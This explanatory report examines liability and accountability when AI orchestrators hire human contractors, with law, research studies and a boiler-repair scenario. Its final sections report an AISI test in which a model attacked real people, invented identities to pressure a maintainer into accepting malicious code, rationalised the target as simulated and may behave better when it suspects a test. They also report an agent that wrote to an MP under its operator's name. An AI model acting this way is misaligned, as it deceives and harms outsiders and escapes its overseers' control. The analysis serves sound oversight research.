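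As with the product liability directive, a contractor in one of the late countries generally can't enforce these rights directly against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for delay, and it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Such fines may speed up the legislation, but they don't compensate an engineer who loses an account in the meantime.

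### Data protection law and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies throughout the EU without national legislation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. It allows exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

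In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million under this rule. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disagrees and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

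Removing an engineer from a network that provides most of their income would very likely be significant enough for Article 22. Giving one $150 job to somebody else probably would not. The case is harder when the orchestrator keeps an engineer in the network but ranks them so low that the offers stop. This has the same effect on their income as removal, so a regulator should treat it the same way, although it may be hard to identify a single decision to challenge.

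The rule may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have differed under that text. The UK has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept a right to human intervention.

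The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruiting people, ending work contracts, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks on the basis of "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". An orchestrator that ranks engineers by past ratings fits that description, but one that sends the nearest free engineer may not. The developer will have to manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it. The operator will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs for at least six months, and tell contractors that the system helps make decisions about them. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

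### The dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Market dismissed an employee in August on the recommendation of Luna, its AI manager. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training, but had taken no contractual action.

Andon Labs reminded Luna of its forgotten attendance policy and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after further guidance, and that people at Andon Labs then approved it.

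EU law doesn't apply to a shop in San Francisco, but its rules are a useful test. Software clearly didn't make the dismissal decision alone. People started the process, influenced the recommendation and had the power to reject it. The standard in the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, as PPC Land describes it, is that reviewers have real authority to overrule the system, which Andon Labs had, and use it when they should.

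It is harder to call this an independent review, because the company questioned Luna's milder proposal, received a harsher one and approved it. If the guidance only reminded Luna of the policy, Luna may have reached the second recommendation through its own reasoning. If the guidance hinted at the answer, people made the decision and Luna wrote it up. Either way, an employee who wanted to appeal would need someone who hadn't helped produce the recommendation and who would listen to the reasons for the late arrivals.

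Petersson, the co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. He also said the company would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical. That check is narrower than asking whether the dismissal was right, because a legal dismissal can still rest on a mistake about who was late.

Andon Labs could give one dismissal plenty of attention, but a manager in a large network might have to review 40 proposed removals in 20 minutes, or 30 seconds each. The manager would still have the formal power to reject a removal, but would rarely have time to find a reason to. An operator can check for this problem by measuring how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the orchestrator. It could also include a few obviously wrong removals and see whether anyone stops them.

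### What the duties would cost

Employers object that these duties raise costs and make flexible work scarcer. The objection is strongest against employment status. In the earlier example, the operator owed an extra £108.40 because the contractor spent 15 hours waiting for jobs. It could avoid this by letting the contractor log on for only 31 hours, or by introducing fixed shifts. Contractors who like to log on whenever they have a spare hour would lose that freedom, and many platform workers have another job or source of income.

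Some workers make this argument themselves. Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026) reports that six drivers joined Uber's side in the Dutch appeal, and that the court found all six to be self-employed. Their views are good evidence that some drivers prefer independence, but not of how common that preference is, because these drivers chose to support Uber in court.

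Earlier legal changes have had mixed results. Deliveroo left Spain in 2021, the year a new law presumed delivery riders to be employees, although it attributed its exit to the investment it would need to compete there. Uber stayed in the UK after Aslam and began giving its drivers holiday pay and a guaranteed minimum wage, but it counted their time only from when they accepted a trip, which gave them less than the judgment seemed to promise.

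The objection is much weaker against human review. Suppose the operator in the boiler case considers removing 20 of its 200 contractors each year, and a proper review takes three hours at $60 an hour. The reviews would cost $3,600 a year, or 30 cents for each of its 12,000 repairs. Explaining every job that an engineer didn't get would cost far more, but the operator has to explain only the decisions that people ask about.

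The reviews could also help operators keep good contractors. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true rate could be lower. Even so, an operator that wrongly drops a competent gas engineer has to find another one, and in January that could easily cost more than three hours of a manager's time.

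## Accountability: who must explain a decision and put it right

The EU's rules on written reasons and human review make platforms accountable to the people who work through them. An injured tenant may want the same accountability from a repair network. A tenant who receives only compensation still doesn't learn why the orchestrator sent an engineer with a lapsed certificate, or whether that engineer also repaired the boiler next door.

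*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the operator is the actor, the forum could be a court, a regulator or the housing association. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman may have no power to fine a landlord for ignoring complaints about gas, but a critical finding can push the landlord's board to act.

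Under this definition, an operator that publishes its error rate each month is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific person or body can question the figures and act on a bad answer. An orchestrator can't be accountable because it has no money or career to lose. It can explain its choices in writing, but a person or a company has to answer for them.

### Paying without explaining, and explaining without paying

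A company can be liable without explaining what it did. Amazon accepted liability for the crash that injured Malcolm Carnwath, so it owed damages but didn't have to justify in court how it managed its delivery network.

A company can be liable for a decision it can't explain. If the operator recorded only the name of the engineer its language model picked, it can pay the tenant the $2 million but can't explain what went wrong or tell whether the same mistake will happen again.

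An operator may also be able to explain its decisions without being liable for the harm. Suppose an operator confirmed that an engineer had a valid certificate and a clean record, asked for a gas reading, and kept copies of everything, but the engineer fitted the flue badly and made up the reading. The operator can answer all the tenant's questions. But if the engineer was an independent contractor and no non-delegable duty applies, the operator may owe nothing, and the tenant may have only the engineer's insurance to claim on.

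### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could know enough about how it would behave and had enough control over it.
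2. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so its maker and its user can't always predict or control what it will do.
3. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it isn't responsible either.
4. Some of the harm it causes is therefore nobody's responsibility.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

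The second premise needs some adjusting for an orchestrator built on a language model, which usually doesn't learn from each job. The model is still hard to predict, because nobody wrote its rules by hand and it can respond differently to two nearly identical requests.

Critics mostly dispute the first premise, because people are often responsible for harm they couldn't predict in detail. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park doesn't know whom it will bite, but has chosen to take the risk. The same goes for an operator that lets an unpredictable system assign gas work. This objection is weaker if the operator took every reasonable precaution and the orchestrator still made a dangerous mistake of a kind nobody had seen before.

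Strict liability avoids the problem by making someone pay without blaming anyone. That may be enough for a tenant who mainly needs the money. But John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm also look for someone who deserves punishment, and strict liability does not provide one. If they can't find such a person, they may want to punish someone who doesn't deserve it.

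Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate treats several separate problems as one. Perhaps nobody did anything bad enough to deserve blame. People may be unable to explain what they did with a system they don't understand, and officials may be unable to justify its decisions to the public. The people who build and use the system may also not see preventing harm as their job. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. For example, software that explained its rankings would help a housing officer answer the tenant, but it wouldn't make anyone at the developer test what happens when a certificate expires.

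Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the system and the organisation around it together. The system should respond to the reasons that matter to people, and at least one person should understand it well enough to answer for its effects. In the boiler case, the orchestrator would not send an uncertified engineer, however cheap, and a particular manager would know which jobs it handles badly. That manager wouldn't need to understand the model's inner workings, which hardly anyone does. But a small operator might struggle to find someone who knows even the model's limits, particularly if the developer replaces it every few months.

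The responsibility gap is probably narrow. It arises only when nobody had reason to expect the harm and no reasonable precaution would have prevented it, and most bad assignments don't meet those conditions.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

More often, several people are each partly responsible. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official on what they contributed, what they knew and whether they had a real choice, rather than placing all the blame on the person at the top or on the group as a whole. Unlike in Matthias's argument, some people are responsible, but it is hard to work out what each of them did.

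Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares a person blamed for a system they barely controlled to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One example in the paper is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. In a repair network, the most likely crumple zone is an employee who has to approve 400 of the orchestrator's assignments in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

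The problem of many hands fits the boiler case best. The developer may have sold an orchestrator that ignored expiry dates, the operator may have switched it on without testing whether it checked them, and the association may have chosen the operator because it was cheap. The engineer took a gas job without a valid certificate. Each of them could have helped prevent the injury, and each can truthfully point to somebody else's mistake. All of these mistakes were foreseeable, so there is no responsibility gap.

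The engineer could still become a crumple zone, taking blame that others should share. It is fair to blame an engineer who knew the certificate had lapsed and fitted the flue carelessly, because the engineer controlled both. But it would be unfair to ignore whoever set up the matching step and accepted a photo as proof that a boiler was safe.

### Cheating through a machine

People may behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments, several of them with dice. In these, participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

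The first study had 597 participants. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who had to specify exactly what a machine would report for each roll and about 50% of those who chose example data to train it. Among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved similarly.

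The 15% figure needs some care, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as partly dishonest. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half cheated as much as possible.

An operator's managers can set goals in a similar way. Managers who would never write "skip the gas reading" might tell the orchestrator to cut the average job from 60 minutes to 40 and let it work out how. If it then stops asking for gas readings, nobody has ordered it to. The exact percentages probably don't apply to managers, who have more at stake than a few cents, but the pattern is more likely to, because a vague goal lets them avoid explicitly asking for something dishonest.

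The researchers also compared how people and machines carry out instructions. For the dice game, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others could earn a bonus by following them. The instructions for machines were not clearly more dishonest than those for people. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, people complied 42% of the time and the AI model GPT-4 complied 93%. In a similar game about paying tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an instruction that specifically banned cheating in that task.

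The human results are encouraging for a network in which a person does the final step. Most people refused to cheat fully even though refusing could cost them a bonus, so an engineer may well refuse to skip a gas reading. An operator would weaken that protection by lowering engineers' ratings when they question instructions.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

An orchestrator may be a team of AI agents, with one writing task descriptions, another choosing contractors and another checking photos. People often do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in teams of AI agents.

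In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because treating the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would cost $108,000, and the budget for all 100 patients was $100,000. This let the researchers see which goal the agents sacrificed.

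One study compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. More capable models didn't always have a bigger gap. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

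On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap between the two. The explanation is less certain for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

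The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Nor did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, which is roughly what a company does when it declares safety to be everyone's job.

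All five models came from Anthropic and none of the tasks involved human contractors, so the results may not apply to every network. But the same failure could easily happen in the boiler case. An agent that checks photos might have access to the engineer's lapsed certificate and ignore it because certificates are another agent's task. The operator could make one agent, or preferably a person, responsible for the whole repair and able to stop it.

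### Putting an AI agent on the organisation chart

Some companies now give their AI agents names and job titles. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes who takes responsibility. Managers in HR and finance had 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. Some managers believed an AI tool had written the documents, some an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others a human employee called Alex. The managers then divided 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI system.

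Across all 813 managers, the label made no significant difference. It mattered only for managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those in the initial survey. In that group, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work caught about 16% fewer errors than those who believed a tool had written it. They also assigned themselves 9 fewer points of responsibility and the AI 8 more. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the shift in responsibility without mentioning that it appeared only in this group. If the group was also 23% of the final sample, it had fewer than 190 people split across three versions of the test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

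In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a manager whose company has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. Luna's statement that any failure of Andon Market would be its own also places responsibility on an agent, although Andon Labs would still owe the rent.

In an interview with Dunham (2026), *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles advises that every agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This is good advice if the owner can also change or stop the agent, as the safety lead could in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues. A manager whose name merely appears beside ALEX-3 on a chart is more like a crumple zone, taking the blame for mistakes they had little power to prevent.

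### Google DeepMind's proposal

In February 2026, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero proposed a framework for passing work along chains of AI agents and people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how the framework would work but reports no trial of it.

Under this framework, a system delegates a task only if someone can verify the result. If a task is too vague or expensive to check, the system keeps splitting it until each part can be checked with an available method. For example, a boiler repair is hard to verify from an office, so the system could split it into confirming the engineer's certificate on the official register, replacing the faulty part, taking a carbon monoxide reading and showing that the radiators heat up.

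Splitting work in this way could also mean that no one checks the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams often failed to test the whole program after the manager divided it into eight parts. Similarly, a boiler could pass all four checks and still have a flue that comes loose in a strong wind. Someone should therefore check the whole installation as well.

Permissions would narrow at each hand-over. Suppose the association lets the operator see every tenant's address and spend up to $500 on a repair. The operator might give the engineer one address, a door code that works only on Tuesday morning, and $80 for parts. If the engineer sends a subcontractor, that person gets no more access than the engineer had. Somebody who steals the engineer's phone can enter only that building, and only on Tuesday morning. The system would also cancel permissions automatically if an agent's reputation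 score suddenly dropped. Applying this to engineers could protect tenants, but it could also lock out a good engineer over a false complaint.

The longer the chain, the less realistic it is for a client to check everyone in it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability, which protects the client only if that company can pay. People who are asked too often may also start approving requests without looking, so Tomašev and colleagues would save most requests for uncertain or high-stakes decisions.

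### A signed report from engineer to client

The housing association is A, the operator is B and the engineer is C. After the repair, C writes a report with the boiler's serial number, the time and a carbon monoxide reading of zero, and signs it digitally. The signature is a code that C creates with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from C's key and that nobody has changed the report since.

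B checks what it can from a distance, such as C's certificate, the location data and whether the reading is plausible. If it is satisfied, it gives C a signed receipt and releases the payment. B then writes and signs its own summary, attaches C's report and sends both to A. A checks B's work, including whether B checked C properly, rather than questioning C directly. It may rely on an independent auditor to certify B's methods. If the repair later causes A a loss, A claims against B under their contract, and B claims against C.

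Suppose C never took the reading and just typed zero. Both signatures are genuine, but the statement they support is false. A signature is evidence of who made a statement, or at least of whose key signed it, but not of whether the statement is true. Adding more companies to the chain would add signatures but no new evidence about the boiler. B could use a gas meter that signs its own readings, although C could still hold it in the wrong room. Sending a second engineer to some jobs would be a better test.

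The signatures become more useful after an injury, because they make it hard for C to deny having reported zero or for B to deny having accepted that figure. This helps with the problem of many hands by making it easier to establish what each company knew at the time. But the reports go only to A, not to the tenant who breathes the air in the flat.

### Records for the boiler case

To explain the boiler injury, the operator would need records from every stage of the job.

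| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the task description mention gas? | The tenant's message and the description the orchestrator wrote from it |
| Why did the orchestrator choose this engineer? | The list of candidates, the certificate dates it had at the time, and the ranking weights or instructions to the model |
| Who decided what it should aim for? | Every change to its goals, settings or model version, with the name of the person who made it |
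| What happened during the repair? | The instructions, the engineer's messages and the gas reading |
| Why did the job pass the final check? | The photo, the approval rule, and the name of any human reviewer and how long they spent |

The third row addresses the problem in the dice experiments, because it would attach a manager's name to an instruction to finish jobs in 40 minutes. The reviewer's time, in the last row, would help show whether the reviewer had a real chance to catch the mistake or was there to take the blame.

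The operator shouldn't hold the only copy of the records, because it could then edit or lose the evidence. Sending a signed copy to the association on the day of the repair would solve most of this problem. The EU's AI Act will require operators to keep logs for six months, which is too short because an injured person in England normally has three years to sue. But the records may include door codes and details of tenants' health, so the operator should delete what it no longer needs and restrict access to the rest.

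Singapore's framework for AI agents, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed and the government launched on 22 January 2026, addresses some of the same issues. The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law points out that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

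Singapore's model governance framework for agentic AI recommends linking each agent's identity to a supervising person or department, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. It also recommends dividing duties clearly, both within the organisation and with outside companies. An operator that did this would know whom to ask about the orchestrator's settings, but would still need a log of changes to them.

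IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies (MLex, *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*, 2026). The new material covers subjects including teams of agents, agents from other companies and automation bias (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, is a serious risk for an employee who approves 400 assignments a day.

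IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. In the boiler case, they probably couldn't oversee all 1,000 repairs a month, but only 300 of those involve gas, or about 14 per working day, and one person could review those properly. The framework is general guidance for all kinds of businesses, so a repair operator still has to decide for itself to record certificate dates and gas readings. The framework also doesn't provide anyone to whom an injured tenant in another country can complain.

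Good records also make it much cheaper to put a mistake right. Suppose the operator discovers that its orchestrator has ignored certificate expiry dates for eight months, sending uncertified engineers to six gas jobs a month. If the operator kept the dates, it can identify the 48 boilers and, at $100 a visit, inspect them for $4,800. Without the dates, it would have to inspect all 2,400 gas jobs from those months for $240,000. Someone at the operator also needs the authority to order the inspections, and the tenants need to know who that person is.

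## Loss of control when AI systems can hire people

The people in charge of an AI system lose control when they can no longer see, stop or correct what it brings about. An operator that discovers its orchestrator has been sending uncertified engineers to work on boilers still has control, because it can see what went wrong, overrule the system and inspect the boilers. A system that can hire people can also have physical work done, which is often harder to undo than a wrong message or payment.

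People who worry about loss of control may mean any of three things. Someone could use an orchestrator to spread a harmful project over many workers who each see only a harmless part. An AI system could hire people for ends that nobody approved. Or a company could come to depend on a network that it can no longer run or understand. These problems need different remedies. Someone who misuses an orchestrator already fully controls it, so giving that person more control doesn't help. A company can become dependent on a network even if it would have approved every hire.

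### Harmful projects split among many workers

Someone planning serious harm often needs helpers, and helpers can refuse or go to the police. Helpers who each see only a small, ordinary task have no reason to do so. JURIST argues that AI agents make it much easier to divide a project this way, because an agent can write hundreds of small tasks for hundreds of anonymous workers in the time a person needs to write one email. In the dice experiments described earlier, most people refused to cheat fully when told to, but they knew they were being asked to cheat.

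Human organisers already use unwitting staff. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign. The Record reported that, according to OpenAI, the operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but people set up and ran the front.

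This kind of misuse therefore does not require an orchestrator, though one could make it cheaper. Hiring strangers by the hour through a marketplace avoids the need for the office, payroll and plausible manager of a front organisation, which could help people who would never manage to run one. But employees who work at a front for months can do far more for a campaign than a stranger who runs one errand for $10.

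### Harmful tasks on RentAHuman

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines what customers requested on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can book people. Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 publicly visible tasks on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the site's launch. Customers had posted 204 through the website and 99 through programmatic channels, which let software post directly.

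Two coders separately judged whether each task was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Impersonating someone professionally | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 |
| Fake social media engagement | 5 | $1 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 |
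| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 |

The median price for all tasks on the site, including harmless ones but excluding two joke listings at around $1 million, was $25 per worker. Most of the abusive tasks cost less than that.

The coders agreed on all but 24 of the 303 tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That seems too high, because 24 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.72 if each coder had marked a sixth of the tasks.

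It is less clear that the tasks the coders counted were abusive. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance tasks asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The coders also flagged a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Either task could be part of a harmful scheme, but a company that keeps opening hours up to date might post the first, and someone might post the second as a joke for a friend. Other tasks were much more obviously dishonest, such as one that offered $60 an hour to attend job interviews under someone else's professional profile.

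Workers could not easily tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from programmatic channels.

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, which looked for things like requests to create accounts or communicate outside the site. The rules flagged 52 tasks, of which the coders judged 51 abusive and one harmless. This is encouraging, since the site seems to have had no such screening at the time, but the test was easy. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and tested them on the same tasks, so the rules may do worse on new ones. The researchers also added two borderline tasks to the abuse count after the rules had caught them, and didn't count test posts or spam as false alarms. The totals don't match either, because the six classes add up to only 35 tasks.

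The study has two larger limits. First, it is a single snapshot of a new site, and 57% of the tasks dated from launch week, when many people were probably just trying it out. Second, tasks posted through a programmatic channel may not come from an AI agent acting on its own. The busiest agent account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, but a person could have chosen all 20 and had a script post them. Conversely, an AI agent that operates a web browser would look like a human customer.

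### Hiring that nobody approved

The worry about AI systems acting on their own rests on four premises: an AI system can hire people without anyone approving each hire, the people it hires can't tell what the work is for, AI systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody approved, and existing checks may not detect this in time. If all four are true, an AI system could get people to do something harmful before anyone in charge knew.

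The first premise is true of some current systems. Luna found and instructed painters for Andon Market, and RentAHuman lets an agent choose a worker and accept the result. Mehta and Deshkumar found that an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently connected to a programming assistant, had posted seven software and design tasks. They suggest that such an assistant could outsource part of its work without the programmer knowing, although they couldn't rule out that a person was running the account.

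When an AI system hires people, somebody still owns the account and pays the bills, which makes it much easier to find out afterwards whose system did the hiring. This is less useful for preventing harm, because the owner may not notice a $25 charge until the end of the month. A few payments may also be harder to trace, since customers priced 13 of the 303 tasks in cryptocurrency.

Workers can also easily remain unaware of the purpose of their work, at least when the task is small. A person hired to phone a library about its opening hours learns nothing about why the customer wants them. Skilled contractors usually know more. A gas engineer who arrives at a flat can see the boiler and would probably object to an instruction to bypass a safety device.

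Workers can refuse a task, which offers protection when the task itself looks wrong. But if it looks ordinary, a conscientious worker will do it as readily as a careless one. The engineer is well placed to notice that a repair is dangerous, but not that it is going ahead only because the orchestrator misrepresented the tenant's wishes.

Another objection is that very little of this hiring leads to any work. Customers had marked only 37 of the 303 tasks as completed, and 35 of those 37 showed no places filled by workers. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some customers get what they want from applicants and never pay. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as asked, and was neither accepted nor paid. But one application can't show how common this is, and customers may have closed tasks they no longer wanted. The study's fill rate for all tasks is also inconsistent.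 It is about 2.4% in one passage (295 of 12,049 places) and 0.8% in a table.

Either figure suggests that an AI agent would have struggled to get much done through RentAHuman in February. By March the company claimed more than 5,500 completed jobs, so the objection is now weaker. It never applied to networks like the one in the boiler case, where contractors already accept 1,000 jobs a month.

### The AI Security Institute's test

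The most controversial premise is that AI systems pursue unapproved goals. The best recent evidence comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

AISI asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks and ran the exercise 122 times. It gave the models internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking to test the limits of their abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten runs a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

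In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. In another run, a model left public messages offering to cooperate with other AI agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

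Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers recreated the situation without internet access and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the notes the model used to track its progress. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

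With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it went back to work, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers often use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

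The researchers also gave eight models 100 simulated exercises to measure how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in between zero and 8%. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, at 1% or less, but they were also better at recognising that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave well mainly when they suspect a test.

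Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task AISI had given it, by means AISI had not approved, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. These results therefore support a slightly different claim from the premise. The task was also unusual, because in some runs AISI had set it up wrongly, which led the model to believe it could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told it not to deceive people.

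In a repair network, an AI system that pursues its assigned goal by unapproved means is probably a more realistic danger than one with a secret ambition. An orchestrator that has to restore heating by Friday could tell an engineer that a tenant has agreed to a visit when the tenant has not. It could do this with only a deadline and a willingness to ignore inconvenient evidence.

In a much smaller example from outside the laboratory, the mathematician Hannah Fry and a software engineer gave an AI agent called Cass an email account, a payment card and about two weeks to show what it could do. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that when they asked it to report a pothole, it complained to the local authority and then wrote to Fry's member of parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. Nobody was hurt, but a contractor who gets such a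 message cannot tell that the person whose name is on it never saw it.

None of the models in AISI's test hired anyone. But when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the simulated exercises, its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, rather than that the attack was wrong. People can often get past obstacles that stop software. Access to a marketplace for hiring people could therefore matter most for a model held back only by practical obstacles.

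### Whether anyone would notice

AISI's experience is mixed evidence on whether existing checks would catch such behaviour. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security team noticing unusual traffic leaving a test system on 28 July. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and the alarm came from general network security because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

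Anthropic also missed an incident at first. In July it searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

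This makes severe incidents look rare, at least in Anthropic's testing. But an operator can't apply that rate to its own network, because most of those records probably came from systems with no access to the outside world, let alone to contractors. Anthropic identified two recurring problems in the four cases: the systems tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

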